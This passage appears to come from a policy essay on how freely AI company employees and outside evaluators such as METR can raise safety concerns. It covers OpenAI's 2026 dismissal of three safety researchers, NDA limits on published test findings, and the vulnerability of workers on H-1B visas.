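A similar dispute began on 1 September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, showed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking secrets about model designs to Greenblatt. Its investigators asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to him to disappear. The company fired all three on 1 October.

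Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the reason she heard was accessing an executive's email, which she had opened by mistake and reported within minutes. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

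OpenAI said it had not fired three safety researchers for raising safety concerns, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

The company gave three different reasons for dismissing three researchers on the same day, which looks suspicious, but the researchers could have broken the same policy in different ways. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but they are also a common security precaution. The company could strengthen its case by telling the three in writing what they had disclosed and to whom.

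Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules on what employees may tell auditors. Such rules would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

### Testers who depend on the company

Outside testers of AI systems are in much the same position as David Kern, the doctor who signed a factory's confidentiality agreement and later found lung disease among its workers. They are not employees, but they learn the company's secrets under conditions the company sets.

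METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In a later pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

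A developer can also suspend a tester's account. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify a suspension, but worry that a company will use the same terms to remove someone who finds an inconvenient result. Researchers who probe a model uninvited may also face a lawsuit. The federal whistleblower bills cover only people the company pays, so they would not help unpaid testers.

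Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a testing group that loses access to one company's models loses much of its work. It may therefore soften a report without anyone asking it to. A company that cuts off a respected tester would get bad publicity, which gives the best-known groups more protection than a lone academic has.

Developers have since promised more access. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", although its employees are not allowed to tell them about model architectures. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic.

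### How freely employees speak

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to build ways to slow the development of automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8 to 10 per cent of employees at the leading developers. No similar petition by tobacco or 3M scientists appears in the history of those industries.

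The petition is weak evidence that employees are protected, because it accused no employer of wrongdoing and executives signed it too. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed a slower pace in September. When employees agree with their chief executive, their speaking out doesn't show whether the company tolerates dissent. The July signers took some risk, since they could not be sure that their leaders would come to agree with them.

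Criticism of an employer is a better test of how freely employees can speak. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. If OpenAI's account of the firing is true, the company tolerated his criticism. But the employees who told Frenkel and colleagues that warnings had been ignored, and so had specific evidence against the company, would speak only anonymously.

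Several researchers have publicly criticised their employers as they left. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said the industry was not nearly careful enough. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blamed the industry's culture more than any particular rule. These people had already given up their jobs, and they shared opinions and informed judgments, which are legally much safer to disclose than confidential test results.

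In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff objections work partly because companies fear losing talented people. This fear helps a researcher who can easily move to another company.

### Employees on work visas

A foreign employee may find it much harder to leave the company. The H-1B visa, widely used for skilled workers in the United States, requires an employer's sponsorship. After losing a job, the worker usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. OSHA's retaliation investigations often take much longer, so even a worker with a strong claim could have to leave the country long before the agency decides.

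Immigration law forbids retaliation against H-1B workers who report breaches of the visa programme's rules, but that protection does not cover warnings about a dangerous AI model. A well-known researcher may find a new sponsor within weeks, unless the old employer accuses them of leaking and that deters other companies. Brown & Williamson could threaten Jeffrey Wigand's family with the loss of health insurance. Dismissing a worker on a visa can also end the family's right to stay in the country, even if the employer never mentions this.
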